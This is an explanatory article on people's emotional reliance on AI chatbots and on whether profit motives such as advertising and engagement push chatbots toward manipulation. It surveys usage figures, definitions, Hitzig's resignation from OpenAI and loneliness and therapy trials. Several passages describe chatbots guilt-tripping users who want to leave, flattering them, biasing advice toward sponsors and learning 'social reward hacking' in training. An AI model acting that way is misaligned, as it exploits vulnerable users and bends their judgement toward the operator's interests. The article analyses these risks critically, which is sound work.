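# Emotional reliance on AI chatbots and manipulative persuasion for profit

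## Who turns to chatbots for emotional support, and the terms of the debate

People turn to AI chatbots for comfort, personal advice or company. They use general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion chatbots, which companies design around a lasting relationship with the user. The companies earn money from subscriptions, from the time people spend with the chatbots and increasingly from advertising inside the chat. The debate is over whether people can safely confide in a system whose maker profits from influencing them.

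Much of this use is ordinary. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. In *Use of AI for emotional support* (2026), a study of seven countries, the 731 real prompts are mainly about loneliness, stress, relationship conflicts and mental health struggles. Among the reasons for choosing AI, round-the-clock availability scored highest (4.26 out of 5), followed by its low cost compared with therapy (4.12). The Americans in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) also seek advice on big decisions and rehearse romantic and other encounters. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine interaction at Syracuse University, told Newsday that for some people these chats are as normal a part of life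 as taking the dog to the park.

### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People confided in computer programs long before the programs could converse well. In January 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published ELIZA. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences back into questions. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that users opened up to it anyway, which alarmed Weizenbaum. In the late 1990s, Rosalind Picard, also at MIT, found that people responded well to computers that simulated empathy, according to *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’* (Pillay, 2026).

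Commercial products followed in the 2010s, and Rijo traces the main ones. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as an empathetic social chatbot. Its operator claims about 660 million users, an unaudited figure. The company Luka released Replika in 2017, after its founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public a year later, with characters written by users. By May 2026 it had over 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters.

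OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a general tool, and much emotional use now happens there. The company says it did not design the product to replace or mimic human relationships, but even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Pillay put its audience at more than 800 million people a week in February 2026. If one in twenty of them sought comfort from it, that would be about twice as many people as use Character.AI in a month.

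A chatbot can feel like company because it combines a language model with a persona, a memory and human-like cues. The model has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can produce a fitting reply to almost anything, but on its own it has no settled character and keeps nothing once a conversation ends. Developers give it a persona, a description of who the chatbot is supposed to be, which it works from in each reply. They also add software that stores details from earlier chats and feeds them back in, so the chatbot can ask on Tuesday how Monday's interview went. The human-like cues listed in court documents about Character.AI, which Rijo summarises, are typing indicators, an occasional "um" or "uh", pauses that imitate a person composing a message, and a voice with tone and inflection. These cues make the output easier to mistake for a person's without improving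 the answer.

Other cues come from what the chatbot says. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. The researchers call this relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning that the chatbot acts as if it wants a bond. General-purpose models increasingly show it too. The team had another AI model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by almost a point a year.

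The boundary between assistant and companion is therefore blurry, and lawmakers have had trouble drawing it. California's 2025 statute defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many interactions. New York's definition covers systems that remember the user between sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Rijo concludes that a product's function determines whether these laws cover it, regardless of how it is marketed. That seems slightly too strong, since both statutes exempt systems that companies market for efficiency or technical help, so it is arguable whether they cover an assistant like ChatGPT.

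### How common emotional use is

Before their experiment began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, a sample of British adults matched to the census. A third (33%) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) turned to general-purpose assistants, and only 5% to an AI made for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have used it in this way. All the participants had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI, so they may have been keener on the technology than British adults in general.

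The highest figures from global polling come from the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in 70 countries about AI. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 67% use AI for emotional support at least monthly, 43% weekly and 15% daily. The index draws on more than 6,000 people over seven rounds, though single rounds had only about 1,000 respondents each, according to the project's earlier post, *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. These shares cannot hold for the world's population, because 43% of all adults would be well over two billion people, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts weekly users of the leading AI systems, for any purpose, at 700 million or more. The figures make sense as a description of people who already use AI, which is how Pillay reports them.

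In other surveys, the figures depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. The Pew Research Center asks narrowly and gets low figures for both adults (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026) and teenagers (*How Teens Use and View AI*). Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, gets higher ones, but for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) it put its question about feelings only to children who already use AI. Its 2025 survey, which CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* summarises, produced the most quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have tried an "AI companion". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained that the definition included ChatGPT and Claude, so a teenager who had only chatted with an assistant could count. The newest figure is from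 a November 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, which Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) relays from the news site 404 Media.

| Who answered | What counted as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice from chatbots | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults, February 2026 | Companionship from chatbots | 4% | Pew Research Center |
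| US adult internet users, 2026 | Significant emotional or social interactions with AI | 27% | Elon University |
| US respondents, 2026 | Emotional support from a language model | 31.5% | *Use of AI for emotional support* |
| UK respondents, 2026 | Emotional support from a language model | 59% | *Use of AI for emotional support* |
| French respondents, 2026 | Emotional support from a language model | 20.2% | *Use of AI for emotional support* |
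| US teenagers aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice from chatbots | 12% | Pew Research Center |
| US children aged 9–17 who use AI, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% | Common Sense Media |
| US students aged 9–17, 2026 (JED Foundation survey) | Schoolwork, and also company or help when stressed, lonely or anxious | Nearly two-thirds | OPB |
| US teenagers aged 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever interacting with an "AI companion", assistants included | 72% | CSBA |
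| Young people in many countries, 2026 (Gallup survey) | Having an AI companion | 33% | Slashdot |

Three surveys from one year give figures of 10%, 27% and 31.5% for American adults. The 27% figure is broad because it includes entertainment as well as relationship advice and romantic conversation, according to Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*. For British adults, one study gives 33% and another gives 59%. A single percentage is not very informative without the survey question that produced it.

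Even the low end, 10% of American adults, is more than 25 million people. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share is one in five among adults under 30. In the Elon survey, a third of those who use chatbots for emotional and social purposes consider their chatbot a friend, or about 9% of American adults online. The 37% in the Common Sense census is roughly a third of all children aged 9 to 17, and a quarter of that group sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do.

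OpenAI's estimate looks far smaller. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.03% of messages show it. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people in a given week. The rate is about one-fiftieth of the 8% of British adults who told Kirk and colleagues that they seek company or support from AI every week.

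The two numbers measure different things, so they hardly conflict. The surveys count everyone who remembers turning to AI for comfort or company, however casually. OpenAI searched the text of chats for signs of trouble, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This method misses someone who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions it, and it may wrongly flag an innocent remark. OpenAI acknowledges that at such low rates small changes in method can shift the result a good deal, and that its estimate may change materially.

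Emotional use looks even rarer when messages or conversations are counted instead of people. A person who sends a hundred messages about spreadsheets and two about a break-up would answer yes to a survey question about emotional use, yet only about 2% of their messages are emotional. This helps explain why an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions in OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority of conversations. Among heavy users of the voice feature, a small group accounted for most of the intensely emotional use, and a platform-wide average can hide such a group.

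OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate. The 0.15% figure is best read as its own rough early estimate of the share of users who may be in difficulty. It does not measure how many people use ChatGPT for comfort.

### Reliance, dependence, persuasion and manipulation

Much of the argument over these products turns on four words that people often use loosely. Take a student who is nervous about her exams. Most evenings she asks a chatbot whether she will be all right, feels calmer and goes to bed. This is emotional reliance, which means turning to a chatbot regularly for comfort, reassurance or company, and it may do her no harm at all. By spring she cannot settle without asking, panics when the service is down and has stopped ringing the friend she used to revise with. Her reliance has become emotional dependence: she finds it hard to control, separation distresses her, and it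 crowds out other parts of her life. (Any one of these would be enough.)

One evening the chatbot recommends a paid revision course, tells her that it is a sponsor's product, and gives reasons such as the price and the pass rate. This is persuasion, an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does through communication, and she can weigh the reasons and say no. If the chatbot instead leaves out the sponsor, brings up the course just after she has admitted to being frightened, and adds that it would hate to see her fail with help so close, this is manipulation, because it works by getting around her judgement. The steps need not happen in this order, since a chatbot can manipulate a stranger in a first conversation or give a dependent user honest advice for years.

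Researchers and companies do not use the terms "reliance", "dependence" and "attachment" consistently. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for something closer to dependence. Kirk and colleagues, whose trial tested whether attachment grows over a month, measured reliance by whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. They measured sadness at the end of conversations separately, as "separation distress". Common Sense Media reports "signs of AI dependency" because 20% of the children who use AI would find a month without it hard, but that question also covers homework help, so the figure may include children who would miss that help without being attached to the AI.

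Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define, and philosophers have explained it in several ways. On one account, manipulation is hidden influence, which works because the target does not see what is going on. This fits the undisclosed sponsor well but a guilt trip badly. When a companion chatbot answers "goodnight" with a plea not to leave it alone, the user can see the plea, and most people would still call it manipulative. A defender of the account can reply that the user does not see the plea's purpose, which is to keep usage up, but this stretches the account to include open influence with a hidden purpose.

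A different account holds that manipulation is wrong because it exploits a weakness, such as loneliness, fear or a predictable error in reasoning. On this account, the timing of the course recommendation matters even if every word of it is true. But good friends and therapists also respond to weakness, and often change our minds by doing so. The account therefore needs a way to distinguish using a person's vulnerability from helping with it, and the usual test is whose interests the influence serves. Applying that test requires judging the company's motives and the user's welfare, which may not be possible from a transcript alone.

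Other philosophers say that manipulation influences people by bypassing their ability to deliberate. This definition covers guilt trips, but it also covers a warm tone of voice, which is usually harmless. It leaves out manipulation that relies entirely on true statements and sound arguments, which can be selected to support only one side.

The accounts also leave open whether manipulation requires intent. Suppose a company trains a model to maximise return visits, and the model learns to guilt-trip users, though nobody asked for that. If intent is required, this was not manipulation, at least until someone at the company noticed and left it in place. If what matters is how the influence works on the user, it was manipulation from the first day. The choice of account also matters in practice. A clear "sponsored" label on the revision course would satisfy someone who thinks concealment is the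 whole problem, but someone who worries about exploited weakness would still object to selling it to a frightened student at that moment.

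## The case that emotional reliance and profit are a dangerous combination

The student whose chatbot sells her a revision course while she is frightened is an invented example, but some researchers, campaigners and former insiders think the companies' incentives will make such cases common. They see a conflict of interest in any business that learns where people are weak and earns money by influencing them, even if nobody at the business is malicious.

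The argument has four premises and a conclusion, and each raises a question that evidence can help to answer.

1. People disclose their weaknesses to chatbots. Surveys of emotional use already support this, though they leave open whether regular use turns into dependence.
2. Disclosure and trust make people easier to influence. The test is whether an emotional bond with a chatbot makes its persuasion more effective.
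3. The operator gains from influencing users or from keeping them longer. In the case of advertising, this depends on whether selling inside conversations works.
4. Users cannot see the operator's aims. Experiments can check whether people notice when a chatbot favours a sponsor.
5. Influence will therefore drift towards the operator's interest. If so, the pursuit of profit should already be making some chatbots manipulative, and manipulation should be spreading.

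Calling the result dangerous takes a further step, since it also matters whether people who confide in chatbots end up worse off.

Daniel Barcay runs the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns against harmful technology design. In *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster*, Barcay (2025) argues that a con artist uses the same knowledge of people as a good therapist. In his example, a 22-year-old asks a chatbot how to impress at her first job interview and is advised to start with her clothes. The advice is reasonable, but she cannot tell whether clothes came first because fashion retailers bring in more advertising money than career counsellors do.

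The conclusion is the least certain part of the argument. A company could drift towards manipulation in two ways. Managers who need revenue could relax its rules a little at a time, or the drift could come from training, which is Barcay's main concern. If developers reward a model for purchases or longer sessions, training strengthens whatever produces them, including tactics that no engineer chose. A model might learn, for example, to mention a course just after a user confesses a fear. Barcay predicts this but does not document it, and it would only happen at a company that trains its model on such results. Concern for reputation, the law and the consciences of staff all discourage manipulation. The premises therefore establish that there is pressure towards manipulation, but its strength is an empirical question.

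### Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI

The best-known statement of the argument came from Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She left on 9 February 2026 over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises the New York Times guest essay in which she explained her decision.

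Her central claim is that users have already created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they believed that the chatbot had no ulterior agenda. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* quotes the passage. The archive holds their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God. She argues that advertising built on it could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand, let alone prevent. People wrote much of this material before the advertising began, so they could not have taken the ads into account.

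Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepts that the models are expensive to run. She also expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's published principles. Raffaele Ciriello, who lectures on business information systems, lists these in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026): the company would keep ads separate from answers, would not let ads influence the answers, would not sell users' conversations, and would show no ads to under-18s or near topics such as health and politics. But Hitzig distrusts later versions of the ads because OpenAI is building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

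Campaigners at the Tech Justice Law Project were less careful in their *TJLP Statement on OpenAI’s Announcement of ChatGPT’s Advertising Pivot* (2026), which accused OpenAI of planning to "monetize users' most intimate chat data". OpenAI can answer that it doesn't sell conversations, but a company can also make money from a conversation by using it to choose an ad.

Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. In its early years, the company told users that they would control their data and could vote on its policies. Those promises did not last, she writes, citing the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of its privacy practices. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes her essay as arguing that the advertising model gradually wore down Facebook's protections. The comparison shows that a company can abandon such promises once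 it depends on advertisers, but it is a single case and concerns privacy more than the honesty of answers. Google Search may be a closer parallel, because people also use it to get answers. Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* that Google's paid placements are now sometimes indistinguishable from ordinary results.

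OpenAI has begun to expand its advertising, as Hitzig expected. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Ads in image generation followed in October, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, reports that guardrails check whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable before placing them. Neither step shows that OpenAI has broken a rule, since the user chooses to enter the sponsored conversation. Ads that people can question were not a late change of plan either, since NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* quotes an OpenAI executive, Fidji Simo, who raised the idea in January, before Hitzig left. The guardrails complicate the argument for both sides,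 because a company cannot keep ads away from vulnerable users without detecting who is vulnerable, and a manipulative seller would want that information.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling" but now defends the ads as a way to serve people who cannot afford a subscription. Hitzig calls the choice between advertising and exclusion false and proposes three alternatives. Profits from one service or group of customers, such as businesses, could pay for everyone else's access. Failing that, an independent body could have binding power over how the company uses personal data ("not a blog post of principles"). Alternatively, a trust or cooperative based on a Swiss model could control the data, with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

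The subsidy would remove the need for the ads, while the other two would leave them in place and limit what the company could do with the archive. Gizmodo doubts that oversight would work, because it says Meta, Facebook's owner, set up an oversight board and then routinely ignored it. Users may not force a change either. In a survey by the research firm Forrester, cited in the same article, 83% of respondents said they would keep using the free version of ChatGPT with ads.

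### How a chatbot can change the person who judges it

Hitzig worries about what a company will do with people's confidences. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the different problem that a long relationship with a chatbot can change what a person wants. Hannah Rose Kirk also led the month-long British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots.

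In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people want. Developers specify or demonstrate the goals, people judge how well the system meets them, and developers use those judgements to train it further. To keep the problem manageable, researchers have usually assumed that the goals stay fixed and come from outside the interaction. Kirk and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when someone talks to the same system for months, because the system can change both what the user wants and how well she thinks it serves her. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system while accounting for this mutual influence.

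Suppose a lonely woman rates her chat with a chatbot out of ten each evening. At first she wants help meeting people. The chatbot is moderately good at this, so she gives it a 6. Three months later she has stopped wanting to meet people and mostly wants to talk to the chatbot. It is very good at that, so she gives it a 9. The developer's chart shows a three-point improvement, but the chatbot may be no better at anything, because she now wants something different from it and it helped change what she wanted.

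The paper calls the harmful version of this "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, a chatbot uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that meet short-term targets, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm their long-term wellbeing. Examples include flattery and emotional pressure not to leave. Both can emerge from training without anyone asking for them, and the researchers think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

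Profit is therefore not essential to the argument, but it affects which targets a company chooses and how hard it looks for side effects. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how far any chatbot has changed its users. It also acknowledges that it is hard to say where legitimate change ends and undue influence begins. Friends and teachers change what we want all the time, often for the better, and someone who takes up running because a chatbot kept suggesting it may have no complaint.

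In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* (2024), Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab argue that people worry too much about AI escaping control and too little about its power to seduce. Earlier media, they say, depended on what humans could produce. TikTok can only recommend videos that exist, whereas a generative model can make endless new material to suit one person. It also reflects back what the person hopes to find. Their research found that people who want an AI to care about them write in ways that draw out caring replies, which creates "an echo chamber of affection".

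Human relationships require give and take, and the essay warns that people who get used to taking may lose the ability to give. It calls this "digital attachment disorder", a term the authors coined and not a diagnosis. They expect commercial incentives to make the problem worse, as happened when social media companies adopted dark patterns to keep people scrolling, and they suggest taxing engagement with AI. They also doubt that people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with AI when the alternative, for many, is "nothing at all".

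The contrast with TikTok is weaker than it looks, because TikTok already has more videos than anyone could watch. The argument therefore has to rest on content being tailored to each user and on the user's feeling that something cares. Mahari and Pataranutaporn also accept that loneliness and boredom drive people to AI companions, and that regulation could punish those who need the company.

### Why the stakes are social as well as personal

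A chatbot's operator trains and instructs the system behind every conversation, so a single decision can bias all of them in the same direction. A pushy salesman can only work on one customer at a time, and the shop next door may employ a more honest one. Schneier on Security raises the possibility that a model's answer to a political question could reflect a party's payment or the bias of the model's corporate owner. The chatbot would not need to be unusually persuasive. The same essay cites two reviews of earlier studies, one covering 121 randomised trials, which found AI models about as persuasive as people.

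Even a slight bias in a chatbot's advice can change many decisions when the chatbot has many users. Suppose one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users asked it which of two hotels to book, and the bias changed one choice in fifty. That would change 160,000 bookings a week, and hardly any of the travellers would notice anything wrong.

Employers might want such a tilt too. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), Richard Lachman, who teaches digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout and the cost of her divorce. The short-staffed hospital offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. Lachman asks, "Who is it working for in that moment?" and adds that nobody else sees the answer. Journalists and opponents can expose falsehoods that a political campaign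 spreads in public, but he argues that an AI writing a different message for each person leaves no trace.

Both the user and the operator can keep a record of the conversation. Outsiders lack that access, though they have begun to get some. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) draws on a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost versions. Labelled ads are easier to study than bias inside the answers, because researchers can count them. To find such bias, researchers would have to ask the same question many times and look for a pattern. A new test account would also lack the months of personal disclosures that shape the answers a real user gets.

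### Advertising, engagement or profit itself

People who accept the argument disagree about which incentive is at fault. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot and competes with OpenAI, blames advertising. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads outside the chatbot's answers would give a company reason to maximise how long people spend and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument also favours its own business model, and the company bought Super Bowl commercials to promote its position. Anthropic grants that ads users choose to see might avoid some of the problems, and it leaves open the possibility of changing its position.

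Others think advertising is only one way of making money from attention. The Center for Humane Technology (2025) described companion chatbots as "a platform designed to maximize user engagement", and that complaint applies whether or not there are ads. A companion app funded by subscriptions loses money when a lonely customer makes friends and cancels. Subscriptions weaken the incentive to encourage more messages, since extra messages use computing power and bring in no extra revenue, but they strengthen the incentive to make leaving hard.

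OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, satirically translates this as "We will optimize for retention, then conversion, then revenue per user." The promise does leave a gap, because a company could keep it and still tune the product for return visits.

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) object to turning intimacy into a commodity at all, which they say companion products do through emotionally manipulative design. On that view, an app with no ads or engagement targets would still be objectionable, because the company sells the bond itself. Schneier and Sanders are also concerned with more than advertising. They object to the priorities of the corporations that own the systems, and want governments to build public models. Ciriello focuses on the "structural conflict of interest" that advertising creates, but he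 too wants at least one public option, and points to Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss system without ads. Public ownership would remove the sales motive, but a government could have its own reasons to influence people who confide in its chatbot, so the proposal depends heavily on who oversees the system.

Comparing companion apps that have no advertising with products that do could settle part of this dispute. If the apps manipulate their users as much, advertising cannot be the root of the problem.

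## The case for chatbot support, and the case that the alarm outruns the evidence

Some people reply to the critics that chatbots do a lot of good, mainly by supporting those who have nobody else to turn to. Others reply that researchers have not yet shown the harms. Someone can hold either view without the other. A psychiatrist might believe that chatbots comfort many lonely people but that some of them become addicted, while a person who doubts that chatbot addiction exists might also think the comfort is trivial.

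### Company, adult choice and free access

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a well-known version of the case for AI companionship in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15, though he gave no source for either number. He doubted that chatbots would replace in-person friendship, which he considered better when people can have it. But many people have less of it than they want, so an evening with a chatbot should often be compared with an evening alone. He added that people already use Meta's chatbot to prepare for hard conversations with a partner or a boss, which should help their human relationships.

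*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help. In the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot, nearly 75% of participants given the chatbot were getting no other treatment, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care*. Neither figure shows that these people would otherwise have had no support. Someone without a therapist may still have a relative to talk to, and people already in treatment have less reason to volunteer for a trial.

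Zuckerberg also argues from choice. "People are smart," he told Patel, and they know what is valuable in their lives. He finds that when a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user thinks it is valuable, the user is usually right. Altman (2025) gives OpenAI's version in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*: "Treat our adult users like adults". He says, for instance, that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should if an adult asks. But for teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of freedom and privacy. The company therefore has to work out who is a teenager, and Altman says it will treat users as under 18 when in doubt.

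This argument has considerable merit. Adults may spend their evenings with television, a dog or an unsuitable partner, and outsiders are often poor judges of what someone else gets from company. Patel replied that people who use TikTok may not be happy with how much time they spend on it, so use alone does not prove that they approve of the habit. Inferring approval from use is even harder to justify if chatbots reshape what people want, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues worry. The argument also defends the relationship better than it defends hidden selling, because an adult who chooses to confide in a chatbot has not agreed to let a sponsor bias its advice.

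The argument about access is that ads can fund chatbot use for people who cannot pay. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presented ads as a way to let more people use OpenAI's tools with fewer limits or without paying. The company announced the ads alongside the American launch of ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription. By August, it was describing ads as a means to "democratize access" in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). A labelled ad for hot sauce below a recipe is a minor drawback for someone who cannot afford a subscription, let alone a therapist.

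That downside falls on people on the free and cheapest plans, since the more expensive ones have no ads. It is also doubtful that ads pay for much of the free service yet. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users, which is less than a dollar a year per user. Ads had been running for about six months at that point, in a limited number of countries, so the share they pay for may grow.

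In March, OpenAI (2026) reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. This is mildly reassuring, although users who did not notice the ads' influence would have no reason to lose trust.

### Early experiments on loneliness

Experiments support the claim that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) first studied Apple App Store reviews to learn why people use companion apps. They found that 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and that the Replika reviews that mentioned it gave higher ratings (4.7 stars against 4.0). Satisfied customers may be more likely to write such reviews, so the team also ran randomised experiments with its own chatbot.

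In the first experiment, in April 2023, participants spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A later experiment, with 1,381 people, compared three chatbots that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 but had different instructions. One was a caring companion, one was a formal assistant that showed no emotion, and one helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The table gives the average loneliness scores, out of 100.

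| Experiment | Activity for 15 minutes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Chatting with Jessie | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| April 2023 | Chatting with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| April 2023 | Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| April 2023 | Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| May 2024 | Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 |
| May 2024 | Formal assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 |
| May 2024 | Restricted chatbot | 36.6 | 37.1 |

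A chat with Jessie lowered loneliness by about seven points, as much as a chat with a person. But the person was a stranger typing to them as part of the same paid study, so the result says little about friends. The groups were also small, with 54 people talking to Jessie and 37 watching YouTube. The YouTube group's scores fell by three points, and with so few people it is hard to be confident that the chatbot did better. (The researchers had excluded about half of those they recruited, mostly over one confusing question, but the results held when they put these people back.)

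The comparison of three chatbots is more informative. The caring one reduced loneliness by about nine points and the formal one by only two, and whether people felt heard explained most of the difference. On that measure, the caring chatbot scored 71 out of 100 and the formal one 25. This is a problem for critics of relationship-seeking chatbots, because the warmth that worries them seems to provide most of the relief. A regulator who made every chatbot sound formal would remove much of the benefit.

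Participants answered questions about loneliness before and after the chat, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, in which they asked only afterwards. The companion group scored 25.6 for loneliness and the group with the restricted chatbot scored 36.9. Asking only afterwards removes one source of bias, but the comparison is still weak because the second group spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything except grammar and sums.

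The team also tested Jessie over a week. Each day, one group chatted for 15 minutes and rated their loneliness before and after, while a control group rated theirs without chatting. Among the 314 people who completed all seven chats, the average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. Their scores after chatting were also lower than the control group's, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days.

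It is less clear that the relief lasted until the next day. The chatbot group's average of 36.6 before its sessions looks similar to the control group's scores, which were 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness also fell in the control group, by about 1.4 points a day, perhaps because participants felt cared for when they were asked each day how they felt. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), though the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

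This was an early result, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open the effect of much longer use. They also warn that apps built for other purposes might not have the same effect. There was no subscription to sell through Jessie and no incentive to keep people talking beyond 15 minutes. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in a later four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults, loneliness rose among those who chatted.

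### Therabot and the New York pilot

Supporters also cite Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) used ads on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants Therabot for four weeks, with prompts to use it, and put the rest on a waiting list.

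Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than being on a waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants said they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional. Landes, in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*, reports that symptoms fell by up to 51% among people with depression. That figure compares people with their own earlier scores, and some of them would have improved anyway. A waiting list is also a weak comparison because the people on it know they are getting no treatment, and the trial cannot show whether Therabot does as well as a human therapist.

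The trial shows that a language model can help people with serious problems, which is evidence against the view that confiding in a machine is bound to be harmful. It is weak evidence about commercial companion chatbots, which, as Heinz and colleagues point out, "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". Therabot's developers built it around established therapeutic techniques and judged it by whether symptoms fell. If a patient recovers after a month and never opens the app again, the treatment has worked, whereas a companion app would have lost a subscriber. Companion apps also have no clinician screening the people who sign up.

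The New York pilot looks more like everyday companionship. Nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot, and the programme reported a decline in loneliness, according to Osmonbekov. She mentions no comparison group, which matters because in the week-long experiment with Jessie, people who merely answered a daily question about loneliness also became less lonely. The pilot is encouraging, but it cannot show how much of the decline came from the chatbot. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, gave a fair assessment of this sort of relief when she told Fortune that a chatbot will not replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing".

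### Whether attachment and addiction are the right words

The second view concerns the quality of the evidence for harm. Its most recent support is a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their team. The team re-examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots to see what the researchers had measured, regardless of what they had called it (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

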